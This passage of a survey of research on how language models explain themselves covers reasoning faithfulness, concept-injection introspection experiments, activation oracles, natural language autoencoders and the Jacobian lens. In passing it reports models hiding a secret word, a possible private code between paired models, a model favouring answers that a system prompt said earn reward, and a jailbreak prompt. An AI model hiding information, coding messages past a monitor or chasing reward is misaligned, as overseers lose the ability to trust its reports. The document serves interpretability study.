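| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Loss of accuracy after the user suggested a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Answering the subquestions in separate contexts made the final answer depend more on the written reasoning and less on the user's suggestion, but lowered accuracy by about four points. The suggestion probably had less influence because it doesn't appear in those contexts, though it could still influence the last step. Splitting the question without separating the contexts made the model more vulnerable to the suggestion, so splitting alone doesn't explain the improvement. These results come from one model, a relative of Claude 1.3, on four sets of questions.

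Other researchers went further and moved the final calculation out of the language model. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, have a language model list factors that matter to a decision, such as where to build a charging station. The model then rates the likelihood of an outcome for 128 random combinations of factor values, using seven phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". BIRD converts each phrase to a fixed number ("likely" is always 80%) and fits a probability $p_j$ for each factor value, so that the formula

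$$p = \frac{\prod_j p_j}{\prod_j p_j + \prod_j (1-p_j)}$$

comes close to the model's ratings. For a new case, the language model only decides which factor values apply, and the formula does the rest. Two factors at 75% each give 0.5625/(0.5625 + 0.0625) = 90%. This makes sense if the factors are independent pieces of evidence. If they are a high income and a secure job, which often go together, the formula may count much of the same evidence twice. Feng and colleagues report that BIRD's estimates agreed with human judgements on 30% more instances than the model's direct estimates did.

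*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) addresses choices between actions, such as which fruit a farmer should plant. The language model lists the relevant unknowns, rates how likely their possible values are and ranks combinations of actions and circumstances. DeLLMa uses these rankings to give each combination a utility, a number for how desirable it is, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. It also treats the unknowns as independent. Liu and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 40% over other prompting methods.

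He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, try to remove two of BIRD's assumptions. They learn what number each phrase stands for instead of fixing it in advance, and they allow factors to interact. With every factor $f_j$ set to 0 or 1, the decision model gives the log-odds of a "yes" as

$$a + \sum_j b_j f_j + \sum_{j<k} c_{jk}\, f_j f_k,$$

where $b_j$ is the effect of one factor alone and $c_{jk}$ is the extra effect of two factors together.

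The language model rates up to 256 combinations of factors in words. IDEA then alternates between improving the coefficients and improving the numbers assigned to the phrases, since each depends on the other. If a case doesn't specify some factors, the language model fills them in together 50 times, and IDEA averages the results. Filling them in together keeps related factors, such as income and job security, consistent. He et al. also criticise DeLLMa for depending on precise numerical utilities from the language model, although DeLLMa fits its utilities to rankings.

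Across five datasets, IDEA with Qwen-3-32B was right 78.6% of the time. The same model reached 71.4% with BIRD and 73.2% when asked directly. GPT-5.2 with chain-of-thought prompting reached 77.9%, and DeepSeek R1 reached 68.1%. The benefit of IDEA depended on the language model, and with the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen it was only 0.2 percentage points better than asking directly.

A person can also edit IDEA's decision model. In one loan example, removing credit history raises the approval probability from 21.6% to 52.3%. When He and colleagues instead told the Qwen models to ignore a factor, its influence only fell by between 6% and 43%. In a user study, experts who edited the coefficients corrected 38% of IDEA's errors, while equivalent written feedback to a model using chain of thought corrected 12%.

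He and colleagues say that they extract a model's knowledge into a transparent form and don't try to make its internal inference transparent. A bank can therefore give the coefficients as real reasons for decisions it bases on IDEA, but not for answers it gets by asking the language model directly. Even with IDEA, the guarantee that a removed factor has no effect covers only the final formula. A language model still reads each application and sets the other factors, so even after the bank removes credit history from the formula, a poor credit record could make the model judge the applicant's job less secure.

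## Self-reports checked against internal states

In behavioural tests and prediction decomposition, researchers compare a model's explanation with other text the model produces. Researchers who can look inside the model can also trace, decode or set an internal state, ask the model about it, and compare the answer with the state. This can distinguish cases that look identical from outside, such as two methods that always give the same answer.

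### Two methods for one sum

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the second gives a last digit of 5 from 6 + 9, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

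When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method, which also gives 95: 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. An observer who believed this explanation would correctly predict the model's answers to other sums, so a simulatability test would not have caught the mistake.

The mismatch probably comes from training. The network learned to predict both the results of sums and text in which people explain them, but training didn't require its explanations to match how it computes the results.

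### Concept injection

It is easier to set an internal state than to trace one. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this by adding concept vectors to the activations of Claude models. He counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description would change if the state changed. A model that calls itself a transformer because it learned the phrase in training is accurate but not grounded.
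- Internality: the state influences the description inside the network. A model that notices it has written three sentences about bread has only read its own output.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers something about its state before reporting it. If an injection merely makes "love" the likeliest word after "I am thinking about", the resulting sentence is true, but the model recognised nothing beforehand.

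Lindsey says his experiments provide only indirect evidence for the last criterion.

To make a vector for "bread", he recorded the activation at the end of the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one. The model succeeded if it replied coherently, said that it noticed an injected thought before writing the concept word, and identified the concept.

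At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials across 50 concepts. Opus 4 performed similarly, and the other models mostly did worse. In 100 control trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one, but some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often did. The experiments predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these rates may not apply to newer models.

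In one failed trial, researchers injected the concept "ocean", and the model denied noticing an injected thought but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The injection influenced the text, but the model didn't report it. Even when a model succeeds, researchers can check only whether it detected the injection and named the right concept. If it adds that the thought feels intrusive, it may be making that up.

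In an experiment closer to ordinary self-explanation, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that reply, the model more often claimed that it had meant the word, and made up a reason for it. A self-explanation can therefore depend partly on an earlier internal state, as the claim of intention did here, even when the reason given is invented.

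### Biases towards "yes" and towards the concept

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions to which the right answer was no, and injections didn't increase the number of yeses. But Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting the Disturbance* that a general shift towards "yes" could fully explain apparent detection in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model could still pick out which of ten sentences they had perturbed, at least when they injected the vector in an early layer.

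Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, tested a more specific version of this explanation on Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). In this version, the model says "yes" whenever $w \cdot h$ exceeds a threshold, where $h$ is the activation and $w$ is a fixed direction. Adding $v$ to $h$ changes this value by $w \cdot v$, and subtracting $v$ changes it by $-w \cdot v$, so at most one of the two could turn a "no" into a "yes". Yet for 23.3% of pairs of readily detected concepts, steering from either concept toward the other triggered detection, which a single "yes" direction can't explain.

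A second possibility is that the injection makes the model more likely to mention bread, and claiming to detect a thought about bread is the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues also tried a prompt that penalised any mention of a concept, and still found a moderate detection rate with no false positives.

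They found that training strongly affects these reports. The table shows results for three versions of Gemma 3 27B. For the last version, they removed a direction associated with refusals.

| Version | Detection | False positives | Detected and correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% | Not given |
| After chat training | 10.8% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 24.1% |

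The first version said "yes" about equally often with and without an injection, so its high detection rate doesn't show that it could detect injections. The improvement in the last version suggests that chat training had taught the model to deny having internal states even when it could detect a change in them. A "no" is therefore weak evidence that a model has no information about its state.

### Asking after the injection has ended

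In most of these experiments the injection continues while the model answers, so it could affect the answer directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed a fixed exchange, then turned the steering off and asked the model about the injection. The injection could then influence the answer only through the stored vectors that attention heads read from earlier tokens.

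With a plain prompt, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier activations raised these figures to 0.8% and 39.9%. The probability of "yes" shifted by less than 0.2 points on factual control questions, but by up to 25.8 points on questions about which people often have misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Some of the effect may therefore come from greater uncertainty.

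Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts at a time. In the best setting, a late layer identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Over all nine concepts, the layer carried 1.66 bits of information about which one had been injected, out of a possible $\log_2 9 = 3.17$. A general rise in uncertainty would not reveal which concept had been injected.

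The results depend heavily on the prompt. The highest detection accuracy, 84%, came from a vague question with meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. These results are good evidence that information about an injection can persist and affect a later answer, but poor evidence that models will report it reliably.

### Detecting only that something is unusual

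A model might detect that its state is unusual without knowing why. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that an injection always makes the state unusual, so Lindsey's design can't separate detecting an unusual state from knowing its cause. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but injected nothing into its activations.

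When the only choices were injection and no injection, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often called these trials injections, which is partly excusable because neither choice described them well. The fairer test added "textual manipulation" as an answer. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, Qwen mostly chose no intervention, and Gemma-3-27B also failed. The team couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

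Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect that a concept has been injected without being able to identify it. Macar and colleagues' circuit analysis partly supports this. They describe features that respond to many kinds of injection and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Identifying the concept relies on largely different mechanisms in later layers.

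The most precise test of whether a model can locate an injected concept came in September 2026. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten tokens, or at none, and asked the model for the position. (The first author is Jiahong Zou, not the Zou of representation engineering.) They read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model couldn't use its own text as a clue. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

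| Model | Right position, after an injection | "None", without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so these rates are not typical of all concepts. Llama was also unreliable without an injection, correctly answering "none" only 13% of the time when the digits were in shuffled order.

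Zou, Sun and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of attention heads. A group of 32 "gate" heads affects whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two later "router" heads help select the position. To separate these roles, the researchers combined gate outputs from an injection at one position with router outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router's position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's position in only 3% to 5%.

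Random vectors of the same size left accuracy below chance, so the models weren't just detecting large disturbances. But the experiment doesn't rule out a subtler kind of anomaly detection. Zou, Sun and colleagues consider this compatible with introspection, since they count detecting an internal change as introspective access if it meets Lindsey's criteria. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its state as its own. They argue that a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a vector passes a threshold would be accurate without monitoring itself in this way.

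The content of a report matters more than this dispute for explaining answers. Knowing that something unusual happened at the sixth token wouldn't tell a user why the model rejected a loan. It is also uncertain how much of the mechanism operates in ordinary use. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) finds moderate overlap between the heads used to report artificial signals and those used to report natural ones, which suggests that the injection experiments aren't entirely artificial.

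### Comparing stated facts with decoded ones

In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) try to decode the model's state without changing it. They use questions that need an intermediate fact, like the question about Dallas and Austin. For example, a model asked which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from can first identify Ingmar Bergman and then answer "Sweden".

The model answers the question and then explains its answer. A second language model extracts the intermediate fact from the explanation. Bhan and colleagues then use Patchscopes, a method that prompts a model to put an activation into words, to look for the same fact in the activations that preceded the answer. For an explanation with $p$ concepts, the faithfulness score is

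$$F = \frac{\text{number of stated concepts found inside}}{p}.$$

Here each explanation has one intermediate fact, so the score is 0 or 1. In one example, the explanation of a correct answer named the linguist Morris Halle, while the decoded activations pointed to Noam Chomsky.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Faithful explanations of correct answers | Faithful explanations of wrong answers |
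|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.1% | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.6% | 60.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 22.3% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.2% | 51.1% | 32.6% |

Explanations of wrong answers were often faithful, which makes sense if the model did use a wrong intermediate fact. But finding "Bergman" in the activations doesn't show that the model used it to reach "Sweden". A swap, like the one that replaced Texas with California, would be stronger evidence. *NeuroFaith* also describes a version that manipulates concepts and measures their influence, though not for these questions.

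### Training models to explain themselves

If models don't explain their computations well by default, researchers can try to train them to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on three tasks: describing what activates a feature, predicting the result of activation patching, and predicting whether deleting part of the input would change the answer. The deleted part could be a hint, so the third task resembles a planted-cue test. The researchers obtained the correct answers with interpretability methods or by rerunning the model.

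In one study, researchers kept one copy of Llama-3.1-8B fixed as the target and trained other models to explain it, including a second copy of the same model. To describe a feature, the explainer receives the target's activation as if it were an input token. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, work in much the same way. If a model has privileged access to its own workings, the second copy should learn to explain the target better than the other models do.

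The first column of scores shows how closely the explainers' descriptions of SAE features matched reference labels. The second shows how well descriptions of whole activations predicted where those activations would be strong. Both are scored out of 100.

| Explainer | SAE features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
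| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained translation layer | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained translation layer | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access, since the copy beat Qwen and the much larger 70B Llama. They report the same pattern on the other two tasks. But Llama-3-8B, a separate model from the same family, did as well as the copy on both measures. The 70B model also did much better after the researchers trained its translation layer to match the two models' activations. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from similar activations. The trained copy could still be a useful explainer, whether or not its advantage counts as self-knowledge.

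### Song and colleagues on privileged access

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains privileged access with the example of a person who knows they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) looked for something similar in 21 open models. The probability a model assigns to a sentence directly measures its knowledge of grammar. If the model can introspect, its answer to "Is this sentence grammatical?" should match its own probabilities better than it matches those of a nearly identical model. According to Lindsey's summary, the study found no such advantage beyond what similarity between models would predict. The results for Llama-3-8B fit this conclusion well.

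*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models know their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly software picks each token. High temperatures produce stranger text, so a model can guess from its own text that its temperature was high. This would count as introspection under the "lightweight" definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025), because the setting causes the report. But anyone else can make the same guess from the same text, and models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models' temperatures.

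Song and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition, under which a process is introspective only if it gives more reliable information about an internal state than an outsider could get with no more computation. Singh and colleagues applied a similar standard to experiments in which models learn from examples to predict labels based on their own activations. Simple probes given only the input embeddings did at least as well as the models, so predicting the labels didn't require access to later activations.

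Concept injection passes this test if the outsider sees only the text, because the text is the same with and without an injection. If the outsider can also read activations, a simple probe might detect injections more reliably than Opus 4.1, which detects 20% of them, and with far less computation. The model's report would then no longer meet the stricter definition, but it would still give users who see only the text information they couldn't get otherwise.

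Self-prediction provides some positive evidence. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and the models did this better than other models trained on the same behaviour. But they had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, where an explanation of hidden influences would be most useful. Models' own explanations also have a small advantage in simulatability tests, but this is hard to interpret because the comparison used models from other families, whose behaviour may be less similar.

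### When the internal method is wrong

If a self-report disagrees with a measured state, the measurement may be at fault. Suppose two models give faithful explanations 80% of the time. For the first, a decoder finds the stated fact in 75% of these cases, and it also finds it in 10% of the unfaithful cases by mistake. The measured faithfulness is

$$0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.62.$$

If the decoder finds only 55% of the faithful facts in the second model, the result falls to 0.46, even though that model's explanations are just as good. The difference between the largest and smallest Gemma models in the *NeuroFaith* results could have a similar cause. Li and colleagues' references have a related problem, because most of them are automatic labels for SAE features, and a model trained on wrong labels learns to repeat the mistakes.

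The verdict in the addition case depends on the attribution graph. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* gives a different account for three other models, in which they represent numbers along a helix and add them by manipulating it. A helix can combine a number's size with its place in a repeating cycle, so the two accounts may be related. Neither matches the schoolbook method, so the verdict on Haiku's explanation would probably be the same under both. But a model that described adding by combining an approximate size with a last digit might pass under only one of the two accounts.

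Researchers using concept injection know when they have changed a model's activations, so they can check, without interpreting the activations, whether it detects the change. To check whether it names the right concept, they also need to know what the injected vector represents. When Lindsey injected the negatives of his concept vectors, Opus 4.1 detected them about as often as the originals and gave words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". Nobody knows what the negated vectors represent, so researchers can't check these answers.

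## Translating activations into words

If nobody knows what a vector represents, researchers can give it to a language model and ask for a description. Several tools now do this. They start from activations, as representation engineering does, and return text like a self-explanation. Some also borrow from mechanistic interpretability. Their output is easier to read than a list of features or an attribution graph, but a language model can write a fluent description even of a vector it can't interpret.

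### SelfIE

Language models can summarise a passage in their prompt. In *SelfIE*, Haozhe Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) used this ability to interpret activations by putting an activation where the passage would be. They ran LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on a text and saved one activation. Then they gave the same model a prompt with placeholder tokens, replaced the placeholders' vectors at an early layer with the saved activation, and let the model continue from "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". The method requires no training.

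The SelfIE paper tests the method on descriptions of a text-based game in which an object ends up in one of two states. A model with 70 billion weights named the right state from the object's activation alone 60% to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. It was about as accurate as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. Models with 7 and 13 billion weights did worse, mainly because they often didn't follow the instruction to choose one of the two states. When they did choose, they were about as accurate as the larger model.

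A model that has started a sentence tends to finish it, whatever the activation contains. If the activation represents only Mount Everest, the description may still read "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". Chen and colleagues therefore give each word a relevancy score:

$$\text{relevancy} = p(\text{word} \mid \text{earlier words, activation}) - p(\text{word} \mid \text{earlier words}).$$

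Suppose the activation raises the probability of "Everest" from 0.05 to 0.90, but raises the probability of "tourist" only from 0.40 to 0.41. The scores are 0.85 and 0.01, so "tourist" comes from the sentence, not the activation.

A high score shows that the activation affected the word, but not that the same idea was present in the original computation. When the researchers applied SelfIE to a jailbreak prompt that got LLaMA to give harmful answers, the descriptions linked a row of exclamation marks to urgency and a user in crisis. LLaMA may have made that link when it first processed the prompt, or only later, when it generated a description of an activation that represented exclamation marks.

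### A trained adapter

SelfIE is also sensitive to the length of the inserted vector. For one SAE feature that is active on event-handling code, it returned "a small hill or mound of earth" at one length, a kind of alarm at twice that length, and a formal meeting at three times that length. All three descriptions are wrong, but they are fluent and contain no sign of the error.

In February 2026, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, added a small trained step before the insertion and left the language model unchanged. The simplest version of this adapter is

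$$f(h) = \alpha h + b,$$

where $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ is a vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, that makes 4,097 numbers to learn. The researchers trained it on vectors that already had descriptions. Some were SAE features with automatic labels. Others were vectors for about 50,000 Wikipedia topics, which they made in the same way as Lindsey's "bread" vector. For the event-handling feature, a slightly larger adapter gave "Event listener and callback function definitions in code".

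To score a description of a feature, they had the model write short conversations that fit the description and measured the share that activated the feature. They allowed each method six candidate descriptions. The table gives these shares.

| Model | SelfIE without training | Automatic labels | Automatic labels with paraphrases | Simple adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.4% | 50.8% | 56.1% | 59.2% |
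| Gemma-2-9B | 28.5% | 32.6% | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.1% | 50.0% | 60.4% | 66.8% |

The adapter can do better than the labels it learned from because it averages over thousands of them, just as a fitted line can be more accurate than the noisy points around it. The fairest comparison is with the paraphrased labels, which also provide several different candidates. The adapter beats them by 3 points in the 8B model and 6 in the 70B model, and ties with them in Gemma. The three models have different SAEs and labels, so these rows can't isolate the effect of size.

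A better test of the effect of model size used the Wikipedia topics and four Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion weights. Pepper and colleagues compared the adapter's descriptions with what each model could write about a topic when asked directly, without naming it. Averaged over the middle layers, the gap narrowed as the models grew, so larger models' greater knowledge doesn't fully explain the adapter's improvement. At each model's best layer, however, the 32B model identified fewer topics (32.3%) than the 14B model (39.9%).

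Much of what the adapter learns is the general style of the training labels. The vector $b$ is the same for every activation, so it can't carry information about any particular one, but it accounts for about 85% of the best adapter's reduction in prediction loss on SAE features held out from training. Even with a vector of zeros as input, the adapter led the model to write generic descriptions in that style.

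They also looked for facts that a model uses without stating them. Llama-3.1-8B completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", and Plato appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On 500 such questions, all of which the model answered correctly, the adapter's descriptions mentioned the missing person or thing at least once for 91.0% of questions, compared with 56.4% without training. This measure is lenient, because the researchers generated ten descriptions at each of 32 layers and 20 token positions, or 6,400 per question, and counted a single mention as a success. Where both methods succeeded, only 4.3% of the adapter's descriptions contained the name.

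### LatentQA and activation oracles

Someone who suspects a model is hiding something would rather ask a specific question than read general descriptions. In LatentQA, Pan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model to answer questions about activations. The training data came from conversations in which a hidden instruction determined the right answers. For example, if the instruction tells a model to talk like a pirate, researchers can take activations from the conversation and ask how the assistant will speak.

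Karvonen and colleagues (2025) extended this to more tasks and called the resulting models activation oracles. They trained the oracles on questions about hidden instructions and on seven classification datasets rewritten as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text expresses a positive sentiment. They also trained them to reconstruct the text before or after the token that an activation came from, a task that needs no labels and so can supply very large amounts of training data. An oracle learns from labelled examples, as a linear probe does, but it can also answer open questions, as in prompting, and one oracle can replace many probes.

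The researchers then tested the oracles on tasks outside the training data. In one, a target model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They gave an oracle activations from this model and asked, "What is the secret word?" The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four tests that involved uncovering a secret or a harmful tendency. They performed better when trained on more data and on more varied data.

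This extra training may not be necessary for describing single vectors. When Pepper and colleagues trained small oracles on their own data, the oracles identified 81.6% of Wikipedia topics, compared with 82.9% for a large adapter. On SAE features, the oracles scored 62.3% and the simple adapter 59.2%.

Questions can also mislead an oracle. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles on Pan and colleagues' data. Rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. One oracle confidently invented a story about memorable brand names when asked about a request for help bypassing electronic locks. The narrow training set probably made both problems worse. But any question suggests what a plausible answer would be, and the oracle may give that answer regardless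 of what the activation contains.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a method that describes an activation without being asked a question about it. Like a sparse autoencoder, their natural language autoencoder (NLA) is trained to reconstruct activations, but it does so from a passage of text instead of a few dictionary entries. One copy of the target model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the original activation from the description alone. The text is the bottleneck, so the reconstructor has to guess anything the verbalizer leaves out.

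The researchers train both copies to reduce the distance between the original activation $h$ and the rebuilt one $\hat{h}$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions from which the reconstructor gets closer. The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

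where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the score is 0.70. The NLAs for three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the score went up. The researchers now start by training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a text. This keeps the descriptions readable, but the verbalizer begins by imitating another model's guesses.

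The two copies could also develop a private code, in which readable words carry a meaning only the reconstructor understands. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on ordinary meaning.

A false statement can help the reconstructor. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text didn't mention. The name indicates the right country, period and kind of document, so including it probably brings the rebuilt activation closer to the original than omitting it would. Other false statements may not lower the reconstruction score because the reconstructor ignores them. Over training, the score rose while the rate of false claims about the text stayed about the same.

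Claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim from a description made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any individual claim was true. All of these checks were on claims about the input text, which anyone can read. People want the tool for claims about what the model is thinking, and it is unknown whether the same patterns hold for those.

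The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the carrot couplet from the earlier study of planning, and the NLA's description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two resulting vectors. This worked about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse". The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering vector may simply have promoted that word.

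A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward, and the model gave even ones. When "reward" was changed to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description, the reconstructor produced a vector that made odd answers more common than random vectors did. But the original behaviour was fragile and didn't appear on Anthropic's public API. Editing also tests the reconstructor more than the verbalizer, because the reconstructor might turn the word "penalty" into an effective vector even if the rest of the description were invented.

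### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced a tool that returns single words and doesn't use a second language model. It builds on the logit lens, an older method that applies the network's output matrix to a middle-layer activation, as if it were the final vector, to score every token. The logit lens works poorly in early layers, which may represent the same information along different directions than the final layer does.

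Suppose the output matrix scores "spider" by the first entry of a vector and "web" by the second, while a middle layer stores "spider" in its second entry. For the activation (0, 3), the logit lens would give "web" a score of 3 and "spider" 0. A matrix that swaps the two entries turns (0, 3) into (3, 0), so the output matrix then correctly gives "spider" a score of 3 and "web" 0.

The Jacobian lens estimates that matrix for each layer in three steps:

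1. Measure how a small change in each entry of an activation at layer $\ell$ would change each entry of the final vector, at the same token and at later ones. The resulting table of rates is called a Jacobian.
2. Average these tables over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

3. Multiply an activation by $J_\ell$, rescale the result and apply the output matrix $W_U$:

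$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The averaging matters because an activation can affect the output in ways specific to one prompt. In a question about legs, for example, strengthening the "spider" activation makes "8" more likely. Such effects tend to cancel out across many prompts, leaving the activation's general tendency to make the model say "spider". The lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Researchers can use these directions to read activations and steer the model, as in representation engineering, but the directions come from the network's own computation and need no labelled examples.

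Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At middle layers the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model was using it, they exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. If an activation contains 5 units of the spider direction and 1 of the ant direction, the exchange is

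$$h' = h - 4\,v_{\text{spider}} + 4\,v_{\text{ant}},$$

and everything outside those two directions stays the same. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping that step for a random alternative of the same kind produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping intermediate steps took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping answers did. This suggests that the model first represents the animal and then works out how many legs it has, and that the swap doesn't change the answer directly through some "8" already contained in the spider direction.

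Unless researchers extend the lens, it has no word for a concept that takes several tokens to write. It may also show a conclusion before the model has reached it, because the average in $J_\ell$ includes the work of later layers. If activations about spinning webs usually lead those layers to produce "spider", the lens could show "spider" from those activations alone. A successful swap is therefore better evidence than a lens reading.

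### The workspace claim

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations the lens finds, which they call the J-space, have a function similar to that of the shared workspace in global workspace theory. According to this theory from neuroscience, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that these processes can read. If they are right, a language model uses this small part of its activations for both reporting and flexible reasoning.

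Their best evidence comes from splitting a concept's representation into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, then swapping each part separately. When the concept was an unstated intermediate step, the J-space part typically made up only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

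They also found tasks that don't depend on the J-space. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. The model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens showed "Spanish" in both tasks, so even a correct reading doesn't show that the model is using the information for the task.

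Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison with the brain. Transformers have no clearly separate input processors, and they share information in a single pass through the layers, without the brain's recurrent loops. They may also lack an equivalent of "ignition", the sudden competitive entry of information into the human workspace. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, were among the experts Anthropic invited to contribute to the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey in May and June, during which the team revised the paper partly in response to their questions.

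The claim is about access to information and leaves open whether a model experiences anything. *J-Space*, a Hugging Face explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Anthropic writes in its summary that Claude without its J-space "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", but the paper says more carefully that the model struggles with more complex forms of internal reasoning.

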